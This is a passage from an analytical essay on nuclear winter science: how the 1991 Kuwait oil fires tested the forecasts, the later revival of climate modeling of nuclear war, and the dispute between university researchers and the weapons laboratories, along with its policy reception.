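Around the Persian Gulf, the smoke had much of the effect the theory predicted. About 100 kilometers from the fires, it had an optical depth of 2 to 3, and its thickest parts let through only about 10 percent of the sunlight. Bahrain had its coldest May in 35 years, about 4°C below normal. Discover reported that temperatures in Kuwait were sometimes about 11°C below normal. Public health experts at a Harvard conference estimated that the polluted air would kill 1,000 Kuwaitis over the following year.

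The aircraft never found smoke above about 6 kilometers, even 1,600 kilometers downwind. The stratosphere in that region begins at about 13 kilometers. *Space View of the 1991 Gulf War Kuwaiti Oil Fires* (Torres, Bhartia and Larko, 2014) traced smoke that at times reached as far west as the North Atlantic. Other researchers thought that traces had reached Hawaii and Wyoming, but Hobbs and Radke considered the amounts far too small to affect the climate there and judged the global effects insignificant.

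The Asian monsoon did not fail either. Thomas Sullivan, a meteorologist at Livermore, later simulated the smoke's path and found it over parts of India that had heavy rain, and over Bangladesh when a cyclone killed about 140,000 people. He thought the smoke might have made the rain heavier, the opposite of what Sagan had feared. But the simulation showed only that smoke could have been there at the time, and Sullivan said the idea needed more investigation.

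The main forecasts compare with the outcome as follows:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crutzen | Smoke over half the Northern Hemisphere, with cooling of 5–10°C beneath it | Strong cooling only around the Gulf |
| Sagan and Turco | Smoke over South Asia or beyond, with droughts and frosts | Little effect outside the Gulf region |
| British and German teams | Local cooling and no effect on the monsoon | Close to what happened |
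| Small | Most smoke rises only about 3 km | Mostly right, though some smoke rose to about 6 km |
| Singer | Smoke rises about 1 km and rains out in three to five days | Too low on height, about right on duration |
| Flak | No nuclear winter, and at most 2 million barrels burned a day | Right about the climate, but more than twice as much oil burned |

Discover concluded that everyone had been wrong in one way or another. This is true, but it understates the errors of Sagan and Crutzen, which concerned harvests on another continent. Several other forecasters got the main question right before the fires' effects were known. Scientists as a group had not endorsed the dire forecast, either. When the wells were already burning, the atmospheric chemist F. Sherwood Rowland told the Los Angeles Times that the consensus was against worldwide effects (*Kuwait Oil Well Fires Threaten Health, Crops*).

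### Why the smoke stayed low

The fires were too weak to push smoke through the layers of stable air above Kuwait. Air in such a layer gets warmer with height or cools only slightly, so a rising plume soon stops being warmer than its surroundings and spreads sideways. Each well also burned separately, and the plumes merged only after drifting some distance.

Self-lofting should then have carried the smoke higher. Around noon, sunlight was heating the smoke by about 25°C a day, and Hobbs and Radke did see some of it lift itself, but not very high. The fires also produced much less soot than expected. Birks had estimated that burning 2 million barrels a day would put a million tons of soot into the air in a month. The measured rate was about 100,000 tons a month from more than twice as much oil, or about a twentieth of his estimate per barrel. Even if Birks meant all the particles in the smoke,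 the amount per barrel was about a sixth of his estimate.

Some of the plumes were white because brine had come up the wells with the oil. Salt made up more than 80 percent of the particles in one of them. Salt scatters sunlight instead of absorbing it, so the smoke warmed less than pure oil smoke would have. The particles also attracted water and readily formed cloud droplets, although forecasters had assumed that oily soot would repel water. Rain probably removed the particles within days.

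### What burning oil wells show about burning cities

The Kuwait fires tested only some parts of the nuclear winter theory. They confirmed that thick smoke can turn day into near darkness and cool the ground below, which Hobbs and Radke called a small-scale imitation of the nuclear winter scenario. They also showed that burning a very large quantity of fuel doesn't necessarily put smoke into the stratosphere.

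If a burning city's fires merged into a firestorm, they would release their heat in one place and could drive smoke much higher than scattered oil wells can. The Kuwait fires provide no evidence on whether cities would burn that way or how high their smoke would rise. They do count against any calculation that starts with smoke low in the atmosphere and relies on sunlight to lift it the rest of the way.

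The soot measurements also suggest a modest correction to the TTAPS estimates. In their 1990 review, TTAPS assumed that 3 to 10 percent of burning petroleum would turn into soot, with an average of 6 percent. In the Kuwaiti plumes, the figure was only 0.3 to 0.6 percent. Hobbs and Radke thought that oil fires in a nuclear war would be more like two burning pools of oil they had measured, which gave 1.6 and 2.8 percent. Petroleum supplied about a third of the soot in the TTAPS calculations, so replacing the 6 percent with the average for the two pools would cut total soot by about a fifth. Even removing all the petroleum soot would cut the total by only about a third.

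The color of the Kuwait smoke counts in favor of the theory. The smoke was paler than oil smoke was supposed to be, but slightly blacker than the mixed city smoke in the 1990 calculations. In those calculations, the smoke was assumed to scatter 60 to 65 percent of the light it blocked and absorb the rest. The Kuwait smoke scattered 50 to 60 percent.

It is harder to judge how much smoke rain would remove. TTAPS had lowered their estimate of the initial removal to between 10 and 25 percent, and the Kuwaiti particles suggest that this was too low. But salt and sulfur from the oil fields helped those particles attract water, and city smoke might not behave the same way.

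In The Demon-Haunted World, one of his last books, Sagan listed the Kuwait forecast among his mistakes, writing that "not much smoke reached stratospheric altitudes and Asia was spared". He added that he had not sufficiently stressed how uncertain the calculations were. That explains well what went wrong on Nightline, but "not much" was generous to his forecast, since the aircraft had found no smoke even halfway to the stratosphere.

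### A lost election and several prizes

In 1992, about a year after the Kuwait forecast, members of the National Academy of Sciences challenged Sagan's nomination and voted it down. Some of them thought his research did not merit election, while his defenders blamed envy of his fame. His former wife Lynn Margulis, a biologist and Academy member, told him that colleagues also resented his outspokenness on nuclear winter.

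Sagan's work on nuclear winter may well have lost him votes, but his trouble with fellow scientists began much earlier. Harvard had refused him tenure in the late 1960s, and colleagues were complaining about his publicity-seeking and speculation long before 1983. The television series Cosmos had then made him the best-known scientist in America. The columnist William F. Buckley, quoted by Smithsonian magazine, said Sagan was so arrogant that people might have confused the two of them. Nobody can tell from one vote how much of the opposition came from his claims about nuclear winter, his predictions about Kuwait or his fame from Cosmos.

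Two years later the Academy gave Sagan its Public Welfare Medal, which honors the use of science for the public good. It probably would not have done so if it had considered his public work disgraceful, although the people who choose a medalist may disagree with the members who vote in an election.

His colleagues did well. Turco won a MacArthur fellowship in 1986, at the height of the controversy. Toon received NASA medals for scientific achievement in 1983 and 1989. Crutzen shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two others for his work on the ozone layer. One of them was Rowland, who had told the Los Angeles Times that the Kuwait fires would not affect the whole world.

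Crutzen's prize is useful evidence because he had made much the same failed forecast as Sagan, in language at least as strong. A bad public forecast evidently did not ruin a scientist with an outstanding research record. Sagan had done less of the research but had spoken about it publicly far more, so the public associated the theory with him and critics targeted him. Prizes are still a crude measure of a scientist's standing, because they usually reward work other than the forecast and don't show whether it lost the scientist grants or jobs.

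### Why the research stopped

The theory lost standing sooner and more clearly than the scientists did. Scouras and colleagues found that publications on nuclear winter peaked soon after 1983, fell to one or two a year in 1987 and essentially stopped by 1994. The lull lasted until 2007. They counted only selected policy papers and studies that covered the whole sequence from smoke to climate, so work on a single step, such as how smoke absorbs light, could continue without being counted. For example, several federal agencies helped pay for the flights over Kuwait.

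They offer four explanations for the government's loss of interest:

- The Cold War ended, a large nuclear war seemed unlikely, and agencies moved their money to problems that looked more urgent.
- Nobody agreed on a remedy, and officials didn't know how new targeting plans would affect deterrence.
- The science remained uncertain.
- Politics had surrounded the theory from the start.

Scouras and colleagues treat the end of the Cold War as the most important cause of the decline. This fits the lack of activity after 1994, but it cannot explain the fall by 1987, when the superpowers still had tens of thousands of warheads and had not yet signed the INF Treaty. It is also less convincing for later years, because India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and no revival followed for nine years.

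The timing of the decline gives less support to the other three explanations, at least on their own. The science was already uncertain, the remedy disputed and the politics bitter in 1984 and 1985, when researchers were publishing most. These conditions may have kept officials from reviving the subject later, but they don't explain why it declined when it did.

A simpler explanation for the early decline is that the most alarming question seemed to have been answered and there was little money to study the rest. By the end of 1986 the National Research Council and SCOPE had published their reviews, Thompson and Schneider had called the apocalyptic version very improbable, and the government had promised no research money for later years. Frank von Hippel told Retro Report that much of the public had come away thinking the danger "was an exaggerated concern". That is one physicist's impression,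 but it fits the decline in news coverage during those years.

The number of papers had been near its minimum for four years when the Kuwaiti wells caught fire, so the fires came too late to have caused most of the decline. The failed forecast may have discouraged a revival, and it gave critics a vivid example, but it did not silence the people who had made it. In *Nuclear winter in the post-Cold War era*, Sagan and Turco (1993) argued that the remaining arsenals were still a serious threat and again called for massive reductions.

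### Nuclear winter as an argument against climate science

Doubts about the Kuwait forecast soon spread to global warming. In January 1992 Discover suggested that many people might wonder whether to listen when such "apocalyptic weathermen" warned of it. The magazine said they should, preferably for longer than two minutes.

According to Smithsonian magazine, the Marshall Institute pressed news organizations to balance criticism of missile defense with favorable opinions, and later used the same tactic on climate change. Singer, whose forecast for Kuwait had been much more accurate than Sagan's, became a prominent skeptic of global warming.

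The novelist Michael Crichton gave the best-known version of the argument in "Aliens Cause Global Warming", a 2003 lecture at the California Institute of Technology. He argued that scientists had promoted nuclear winter with publicity and a claimed consensus in place of evidence, and that warnings about global warming followed the same pattern. He repeated the harsh remarks attributed to Dyson and Feynman, which neither man could confirm when Martin asked. He also presented the Kuwait oil fires as the final embarrassment.

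Crichton was right about the publicity and about Kuwait, but his comparison with global warming is poor. Nuclear winter was a forecast about an event that had never happened, while climate scientists in 2003 had more than a century of temperature records showing that the Earth was warming. He also drew the wrong lesson about climate scientists, since they had corrected the 1983 forecast themselves. Schneider, who helped retract the apocalyptic version in 1986, was by 2003 one of the most prominent scientists warning about global warming.

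The argument's popularity shows that opponents of climate policy found it useful, but not that the argument changed anyone's mind. The General Social Survey, a long-running poll of Americans, found throughout these years that about 40 percent had a great deal of confidence in the scientific community. If the nuclear winter controversy reduced trust in scientists generally, the effect was too small to show up in the poll. The poll could easily have missed a loss of trust among a smaller group, such as conservatives who followed the climate debate.

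The nuclear winter controversy may also have affected what scientists were willing to say. According to Smithsonian magazine, the climate scientist Michael Mann thinks attacks on climate researchers have led many of them to emphasize best-case outcomes. If he is right, they were doing what Sagan had warned against in Parade, understating a danger out of caution. But most of those attacks concerned the researchers' own work, so the controversy can explain only a little of this.

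## The revival of nuclear winter research since 2007

Research on nuclear winter resumed in 2007, when Toon and Turco of TTAPS and the climate scientist Alan Robock of Rutgers University began to publish simulations of wars fought with the arsenals of that time. One of their co-authors was Georgiy Stenchikov, who had run the first Soviet simulations with Aleksandrov. As of December 2026, climate modelers largely agree that a large amount of black smoke in the stratosphere would cool the Earth for years, longer than TTAPS calculated. They still disagree about how much smoke burning cities would put there, which was also the weakest part of the original claim in 1983. That claim has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

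### A small war and a large one

Most of the later argument concerns a war between India and Pakistan in which each side explodes 50 bombs of 15 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, over the other's cities. The combined yield is 1.5 megatons, less than a sixtieth of the yield in the TTAPS attack on 100 cities. The 2007 studies estimated that the fires would send about 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, cool the world by 1 to 2°C and reduce rainfall for years.

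Five teragrams of soot would absorb more sunlight than a comparison with the 225 Tg of smoke in the TTAPS baseline suggests. Only about a fifth of that smoke was soot, and pure soot absorbs about five times as much light per gram as mixed city smoke. TTAPS also expected rain to wash out much of the smoke. The formula for optical depth implies that 5 Tg of soot spread evenly around the globe would absorb about 9 percent of the sunlight from directly overhead. In the stratosphere, the soot could keep doing so for years. In 2008 Toon, Robock and Turco warned in Physics Today that such a war would threaten the whole world. If they are right, Sagan's threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads was much too high.

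For a war between the United States and Russia, Robock, Luke Oman and Stenchikov assumed 150 Tg of soot and calculated that the average global temperature would fall by 7 to 8°C. According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, they wrote that the cooling could match or exceed that of the coldest part of the last ice age. The average includes the oceans, and land cooled much more in their simulation, by more than 20°C in large parts of North America and more than 30°C in much of Eurasia. These figures are closer to the 1983 forecast than to the nuclear autumn of 1986. However, *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, an overview of the field, puts the coldest point two to three years after the war, while TTAPS expected the worst cold in the first months.

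The 150 Tg soot estimate deserves more suspicion than the cooling calculated from it. It is more than three times the soot in the TTAPS baseline, although the world's arsenals have shrunk by about four-fifths since 1986. The Rutgers group gets it by assuming about 4,400 explosions of 100 kilotons each, all of them over cities. In a real war, many warheads would be aimed at missile silos and other military targets, and each side would probably hold some back. So 150 Tg is a worst-case estimate, and people who quote the cooling without the soot estimate behind it are presenting a worst case as the expected result of a war.

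### Six billion deaths and the assumptions behind them

In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues fed climate simulations for 5 to 150 Tg of soot into models of crops, fisheries and livestock. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, give the result for the largest case as about 6 billion deaths from famine (the 2022 paper gave more than 5 billion). They think famine could threaten 1 to 2 billion people after smaller wars. The 6 billion rests on these assumptions:

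- International trade in food stops.
- People waste no food, and they finish the stored food within several months.
- They eat half of the livestock in the first year and also eat half of the crops normally grown as animal feed.
- Each country gives as many people as possible enough food for normal activity and gives the rest nothing. The calculation counts everyone in the second group as starving.

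Harwell and Harwell assumed much the same rationing in 1985. This assumption makes the estimated death toll too low, because no real country would ration food so ruthlessly. The calculation also leaves out the loss of fertilizer, seeds, transport and labor, as well as fallout and ultraviolet light. For these reasons, Robock and colleagues think current models probably underestimate the harm.

Other assumptions make the toll too high, namely that farmers do not switch to hardier crops or move production to warmer places, that nobody develops new sources of food, and that even neighboring countries with functioning governments stop trading. Far fewer people could die if the world responded well. The estimate of 6 billion deaths therefore applies to a case in which the smoke is near its maximum and the response is poor, and nobody has estimated how likely that combination is.

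The harvest estimate for the small war needs fewer assumptions. Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues used several crop models and found that 5 Tg of soot would reduce world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12 percent in the first year. As Robock and colleagues point out, this loss is much larger than the worst natural variations on record. But the estimate still depends on 5 Tg of soot reaching the stratosphere.

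### The same war with and without a nuclear winter

University scientists and American weapons laboratories have studied the same hypothetical war between India and Pakistan and reached opposite conclusions. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) compares their methods step by step.

Michael Mills, Toon, Robock and Julia Lee-Taylor published the more alarming result in 2014, in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*. They placed 5 Tg of soot over India and Pakistan without simulating any fires. The soot started at heights of about 9 to 13.5 kilometers, based on simulations of the smoke from wartime Hamburg and from a large Canadian wildfire. Sunlight warmed it, and 60 to 70 percent rose into the stratosphere within a couple of weeks. The amount there took 8.7 years to drop to 37 percent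 of its initial value, compared with 4 to 6.5 years in earlier models. In the simulation, average surface temperatures became the coldest in 1,000 years, and frosts shortened the growing season in the world's farming regions by up to 40 days in the second to fifth years.

The estimate of 5 Tg is based on each city's population and the amount of flammable material per person in rich countries, halved for South Asia. It also assumes that each bomb burns 13 square kilometers, as at Hiroshima, and that rain removes 20 percent of the soot at the start. If 2 percent of the burned fuel became soot, a middling value by the standards of the 1980s, the fires would have to consume about 24 grams of fuel per square centimeter to reach 5 Tg. That is within the range of 12 to 47 grams estimated for the wood in Hamburg, so the estimate is possible, but it requires South Asian cities to burn about as well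 as Hamburg did in 1943.

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos published *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*. They simulated the explosion, the fire and the rising smoke, then put the smoke into the climate model Mills had used. Their laboratory designs nuclear weapons, and they were reluctant to pick a foreign city as a target, so they used a suburb of Atlanta for which they had data on buildings and vegetation. The fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, but most of it stayed below 9 kilometers, where rain removed 78 percent within two months. No simulation produced a nuclear winter, and the effects on global temperature were small and detectable only in the first five years.

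The Los Alamos team also ran the climate model with 5 Tg of soot at about the height Mills had chosen, and got effects similar to those in earlier studies. This is the most useful experiment in the dispute because it shows that the two groups largely agree about how the climate responds to soot. Their soot totals weren't very different either. Reisner and colleagues counted all the carbon in the burned fuel as soot, so they got nearly three-quarters as much as Mills from a place with far less to burn. The results differed mainly because of the height of the smoke, which depends on the fire.

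### Two definitions of the worst case

Both groups were trying to simulate the worst fire. For Mills and colleagues, that was a firestorm in every city. According to Hess, the usual criteria for a firestorm are an area of at least 1.3 square kilometers, half of its buildings burning at once, at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimeter, and wind below about 13 kilometers an hour. For the Los Alamos team, it was a mass fire in buildings that were still standing. The team saw concrete buildings in satellite pictures of Indian and Pakistani cities and thought these would often collapse, leaving fires smoldering under the rubble. Leaving out the rubble therefore made the simulated fire worse than the one they expected.

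Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in a published comment in 2019. They made three objections:

- The Atlanta suburb had too little fuel for a firestorm. They calculated 0.14 grams per square centimeter in the 13 square kilometers around the explosion and 0.91 grams over the whole simulated area. Every one of the South Asian targets had more than ten times as much. Even TTAPS had assumed 1.5 grams for suburbs.
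- Los Alamos simulated dry, stable air. In moist air, water vapor condenses as the smoke rises, which releases heat and pushes the plume higher.
- The simulation covered only 40 minutes of burning, whereas the great fires of the Second World War lasted for hours.

Later simulations of firestorm plumes strongly support the objection about dry air. They found that heat from condensing water carries the smoke to the stratosphere, and that moderately humid air supplies enough of this heat. Smoke from the 2017 wildfires in British Columbia reached the stratosphere, and its black carbon absorbed sunlight and lifted it further. This is better evidence for self-lofting than the Kuwait fires were against it, since the Kuwaiti smoke started much lower.

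Reisner and colleagues answered the objection about fuel with two new simulations, one with 4 grams of fuel per square centimeter and no rubble, and one with 72 grams. They did not accept that they had been wrong about the climate.

In 2020 Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory published *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, which simulated fires with different amounts of fuel. With 1 gram per square centimeter, rain quickly removed the soot and the global climate did not change. The soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface when 16 grams per square centimeter burned in 100 simultaneous fires like the historical firestorms. The effect on sunlight lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations.

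| Study | Fuel | Fire | Where the soot goes | Effect on climate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mills and colleagues, 2014 | High, estimated from population | Firestorms assumed | 5 Tg starts at 9–13.5 km and rises into the stratosphere | Severe, with some effects for more than 20 years |
| Los Alamos, 2018 | Less than 1 g/cm² on average | Mass fire in dry air | 3.7 Tg, nearly all below 12 km | Small, for up to 5 years |
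| Livermore, 2020, low fuel | 1 g/cm² burned | Too weak to lift soot into the stratosphere | Rains out quickly | None globally |
| Livermore, 2020, high fuel | 16 g/cm² burned | 100 simultaneous firestorms | Reaches the stratosphere | Cooling, with sunlight reduced for about 4 years |

Livermore's results suggest that each of the other groups reached a roughly correct result for the fire it assumed. The Los Alamos study is good evidence that a war fought over thinly built suburbs would not cause a nuclear winter, but poor evidence about the effects of bombing the center of Karachi or Mumbai. Mills and colleagues chose more suitable cities, but assumed that every bomb would start a firestorm. Hiroshima had a firestorm, but Nagasaki did not, probably because of its hills. Both groups also ignored the clumping of soot particles, which could make the soot fall out of the atmosphere sooner.

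We can learn little from this about a war between the United States and Russia. Hess notes that the stratosphere begins at 16 to 19 kilometers over India and Pakistan but at about 11 kilometers over Hamburg, so smoke from northern cities would not have to rise as far to reach it. The warheads would also be several times as powerful and would burn larger areas. Fires more than about 10 kilometers across can create storm clouds that carry smoke deep into the upper atmosphere. The small war is therefore a hard test for the theory, and even if the theory failed it, a large war could still cause a nuclear winter.

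### What the National Academies decided

In the defense act for fiscal year 2021, Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published in June 2025. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the weapons laboratories, paid for it. The committee's 15 members included a Livermore scientist and the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon. Some members also reviewed classified computer models of the fires and smoke.

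The committee found that scientists understand the climate's response relatively well but know much less about how weapons would be used, how cities would burn, and how societies would cope. It considered fire and smoke emissions the most uncertain part of the physics. It also criticized earlier studies for assuming wars with tens of thousands of large warheads, which no longer match the world's stockpiles. It faulted some for assuming that a country would fire its whole arsenal, when about half was more likely.

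The committee proposed four hypothetical wars for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. Even the largest has fewer than half the explosions assumed in the 150 Tg estimate. The committee also wanted government agencies to organize a comparison in which different research groups run their models on the same wars, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

The committee's report left the central questions open. The committee did no modeling of its own and did not estimate the temperature drop or death toll for any of the four wars it considered. Ross, a historian of the subject, notes that it mostly avoided judging whether some studies were more credible than others. It also declined to rank its many recommendations. Its instructions excluded radioactive fallout, and Solomon discussed this exclusion as a major limitation in an interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic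 Scientists (2026).

The committee's caution is understandable, since a single number would have hidden most of what it found, but a range with reasons would have been more useful than no number. An official can learn from the review that a nuclear winter is possible and that fires are hard to predict, but not whether the committee thought a nuclear winter was likely after a war with 2,000 warheads. At the public launch, committee members urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes", according to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

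Robock and colleagues made the review sound more definite than it was. They cited it as repeating that smoke in the stratosphere "would trigger a nuclear winter", with the potential to alter life on Earth as never before. The words about life on Earth come from the preface, where the committee's chairs wrote that fires could have this effect "if a large quantity of smoke is produced". The committee did not decide whether a war would produce that much smoke. The biologists of 1983 had dropped a similar condition when they moved the possibility of human extinction from their conclusion into their abstract.

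### New results and a UN panel

In 2026 the ozone layer again became a central topic of discussion. Crutzen and Birks had found in 1982 that warheads under a megaton would do it little harm, but they were considering the effect of nitrogen oxides from the fireballs rather than soot. In the simulation by Mills and colleagues, soot warmed the air near the top of the stratosphere by more than 80°C, which sped up the reactions that destroy ozone. The simulated ozone loss over populated areas was between 20 and 50 percent.

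Zhihong Zhuo of the University of Quebec in Montreal and colleagues have now added other pollutants, including organic carbon, to such a simulation. New Scientist reported their results in June (Le Page 2026, *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*). The team compared 5 Tg of soot from a war between India and Pakistan with 16 Tg from one between the United States and Russia. In the simulation, the smaller war did more damage to the ozone layer because rising air in the tropics carried its smoke higher and kept it there longer. Ultraviolet light increased by up to 30 percent even in tropical areas, which could keep harvests low after temperatures had begun to recover.

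These results need the same caution as the cooling estimates, because the simulation starts with a fixed amount of soot and does not test whether the fires would produce it. Zhuo's 16 Tg is about a tenth of the 150 Tg that Robock and colleagues use for a war between the same two countries. Both figures come from published estimates, and a reader who sees only one would have little idea how wide the range is.

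Toon chose the uncertainties as the subject of his Drell Lecture at Stanford University, scheduled for October 13. The announcement, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), begins by noting that estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range from none to everyone on Earth, and raises the question of the most probable loss. That is a better question than the one the 1983 campaign put to the public. Toon's answer is still very high, with hundreds of millions dead from the explosions and perhaps ten times as many from environmental changes and the breakdown of society.

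The announcement also lists what researchers could measure. Satellites can now map the types and volumes of buildings worldwide, which would improve estimates of fuel. Aircraft can sample wildfire smoke to see how it rises. But measurements of smoke from burning buildings are "now non-existent". Nobody has filled this gap in the more than forty years since TTAPS multiplied together their guesses about burning cities, although filling it would cost far less than filling most gaps in the study of nuclear war.

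Other groups have moved away from the question of temperature. Pugwash, an international organization of scientists concerned with weapons, held a workshop in Stockholm in June with SCRAP Weapons, a disarmament project at the University of London. Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) concludes that any use of nuclear weapons would cause a global crisis in food, energy, trade and government, made worse by fragile supply chains. The papers that followed on November 3, Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), focus on the Nordic countries and on getting the science into policy discussions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, similarly argues in *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* that even a limited exchange could cause food prices to soar and water and power systems to collapse.

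This argument has an advantage over the famine estimates, because part of it would hold even if Los Alamos were right about the smoke. SCOPE found in 1985 that some countries would go hungry without food imports even if the weather stayed the same. But the argument is harder to quantify, and the National Academies listed the behavior of societies among the least predictable parts of the problem.

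The next large assessment will come from the United Nations. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted to create an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. Its mandate covers the physical effects and social consequences on local, regional and planetary scales, including fallout, which the National Academies had to leave out, as well as climate, public health, farming and the world economy. The panel is due to report to the General Assembly in 2027 and has not yet published its findings. Ross calls the panel's work the first UN study of the subject since 1988.

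### Advice, money and objections

The scientists still attach political advice to their results. In *Earth in Flames*, Robock (2025) announced the book he wrote with Toon and hoped that the book and the National Academies' review would remind the world of the dangers of keeping nuclear arsenals. The book compares the death of the dinosaurs with possible human extinction, but the famine studies offer no support for that prospect, even in their largest case. In their 2026 article, Robock and colleagues recommended the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons as a way to act on disarmament.

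Their more immediate demands are modest ones, that Congress make the Pentagon study all the effects of nuclear weapons and take the results into account in its planning. Unlike Sagan, they do not derive a safe number of warheads from the physics. The article puts the proposals for research and disarmament in the same few paragraphs, but an official could accept the first without accepting the second.

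Strategists object that too much attention to humanitarian effects could weaken deterrence, because an enemy might conclude that the United States would not use its weapons for fear of damaging the climate. Robock and Toon have argued for years that this fear would be justified. They call a nuclear attack "self-assured destruction", since the smoke would ruin the attacker's own harvest even if nobody fired back. Sagan made the same argument when he said a first strike would be suicide, and it is just as weak for a strike on remote missile silos.

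Ossoff (2016) reported in the Bulletin that the French and Russian governments also objected, considering such studies either nothing new or too inconclusive to affect policy. The scientists have responded by asking for more research, which is a fair reply to the complaint that the evidence is inconclusive. They have a harder time answering people who would keep the weapons however bad the results, as Weinberger would have in 1985.

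Some people who share the scientists' fears have a newer worry. In May, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists asked whether studies of limited wars might make countries more likely to use nuclear weapons, by suggesting that a small enough war would spare the climate. Sagan had worried in 1983 that a country might attack just below the threshold for nuclear winter. Hiding the results would be a poor solution, but researchers can at least state that a war planned as limited may not stay limited.

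Ross sees the scientific dispute largely as one between universities and weapons laboratories. In Ross's account, university scientists find severe effects, while the laboratories, which benefit from a large arsenal, play them down and do not collaborate with their critics. Ross gives the example of Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos, who told the National Academies' committee in 2023 that the research had implications for national security and that scientists should be "very even handed". Ross replies that preferring moderate estimates regardless of the evidence is itself a bias. Ross is right about that, but the division is less clear than Ross suggests, because Livermore also designs weapons and its 2020 study found that firestorms could cool the Earth.

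Funding could bias the research on both sides. Toon complains in his announcement that no federal agency has developed a research program, and Robock and colleagues report that key agencies offer no funds for the subject, though the government did pay for the National Academies' review and both laboratory studies. University researchers have relied heavily on private donors, including Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which worry about global catastrophes. Such donors have a reason to support scientists who take a catastrophe seriously, just as a weapons agency has a reason to welcome reassuring results. An open comparison of models, as the National Academies proposed, would make it harder for either kind of sponsor to influence the outcome.

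### Little change in nuclear policy

No nuclear-armed government is known to have changed its arsenal or war plans because of the new studies. In 2024 another National Academies report, which Robock and colleagues quote, found that the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency still modeled only the immediate military effects of nuclear explosions, chiefly blast and some fallout. The agency's predecessor had warned of "atmospheric trauma" in its 1984 briefing. The preface to the 2025 review opens with Weinberger's 1985 statement that possible effects on the climate "only strengthen the basic imperative" of preventing nuclear war.

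Arms control has meanwhile weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and in May the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a statement at their review conference for the third time in a row. Nine countries have about 12,000 nuclear weapons, and the number is growing. Poor relations between the powers explain this far better than doubts about smoke, but warnings of nuclear winter have not been enough to prevent it.

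The studies have had more influence on countries without nuclear weapons. According to Ross, the danger to the climate was an important reason for governments to support the treaty banning the weapons. A special UN conference adopted the treaty in 2017, and about 100 countries have now joined it. Scientists advising those countries also helped bring about the UN panel. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the panel, and the United States abstained. At the review conference in New York, the Austrian and Mexican missions sponsored a meeting on using nuclear war modeling to support disarmament, as Pugwash's *NPT side event “Effects of a Nuclear War”* (2026) describes.

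These countries could also prepare for a war they cannot prevent. The food researcher Florian Ulrich Jehn argued in the Bulletin's series that such preparation is not morally misplaced. A government can store food, plan for rationing or find crops that tolerate cold without knowing whether Los Alamos or Rutgers is right, since the same preparations would help after a large volcanic eruption.

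## Experiments on dire warnings and advocacy by scientists

The historical record can't show how much Sagan's warnings changed what people believed or how far they trusted scientists, because there is no version of the 1980s without him for comparison. Experiments can test some effects of such warnings. Researchers randomly assign people to read a dire warning or something milder, then ask both groups the same questions. They usually report the difference between the groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

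### Nuclear winter and support for retaliation

The experiment most similar to the 1983 campaign took place in January 2023, eleven months into Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Ingram (2023), in *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, polled 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons online for a research center at Cambridge. Half of each national sample spent a minute looking at two graphics about nuclear winter, based on the 2022 famine study by Xia, Robock and colleagues. Everyone then read fictional news reports in which Russia explodes three Hiroshima-sized bombs over a mostly rural part of Ukraine, and said which responses they would support.

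Among Americans, 21.1 percent of those who had not seen the graphics supported a nuclear strike on Russia, compared with 17.5 percent of those who had. In Britain the figures were 20.9 and 18.0 percent. Ingram describes the results as statistically significant, but neither country's difference is significant by the usual test on its own. The combined difference is significant, since one that large would arise by chance only about one time in 40. The graphics probably reduced support for retaliation by about three percentage points.

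Ingram gave more prominence to a larger effect, a fall in support of about a third among voters for the governing parties, the Democrats in America and the Conservatives in Britain. The informed American group had 27 fewer supporters overall but 30 fewer among Democrats, so the number among other Americans was slightly higher, at 65 instead of 62. If this isn't chance, the graphics reduced support only among Democrats in America. In Britain, Conservatives accounted for only half of the fall.

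The graphics may not explain the whole effect either. Before reading the scenario, the informed group also estimated how many people a major nuclear war would kill by blast, radiation and starvation, while the other group did not. Thinking about mass death for a few minutes might make people less willing to support a nuclear strike, whatever they believe about smoke.

The poll is also weak evidence about views on arms control, since someone can oppose firing back and still want to keep the weapons as a deterrent. Strategists who fear that humanitarian warnings weaken deterrence could cite the same three points as evidence of harm.

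### Disbelief as a response to dire warnings

A warning can also fail because people refuse to believe it. In *Apocalypse Soon*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) proposed that dire messages about global warming threaten the belief that the world is just and orderly, and that some people protect this belief by doubting the science.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Global warming warnings can backfire* describes the first of two experiments. Students read a news article that ended either with apocalyptic consequences or with possible solutions, such as new technology. Those who read the apocalyptic ending became more skeptical about global warming, especially if they believed strongly in a just world. However, the endings differed both in whether they described an apocalypse and in whether they offered solutions. Neither group read an article that combined the two, as Sagan's articles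 did.

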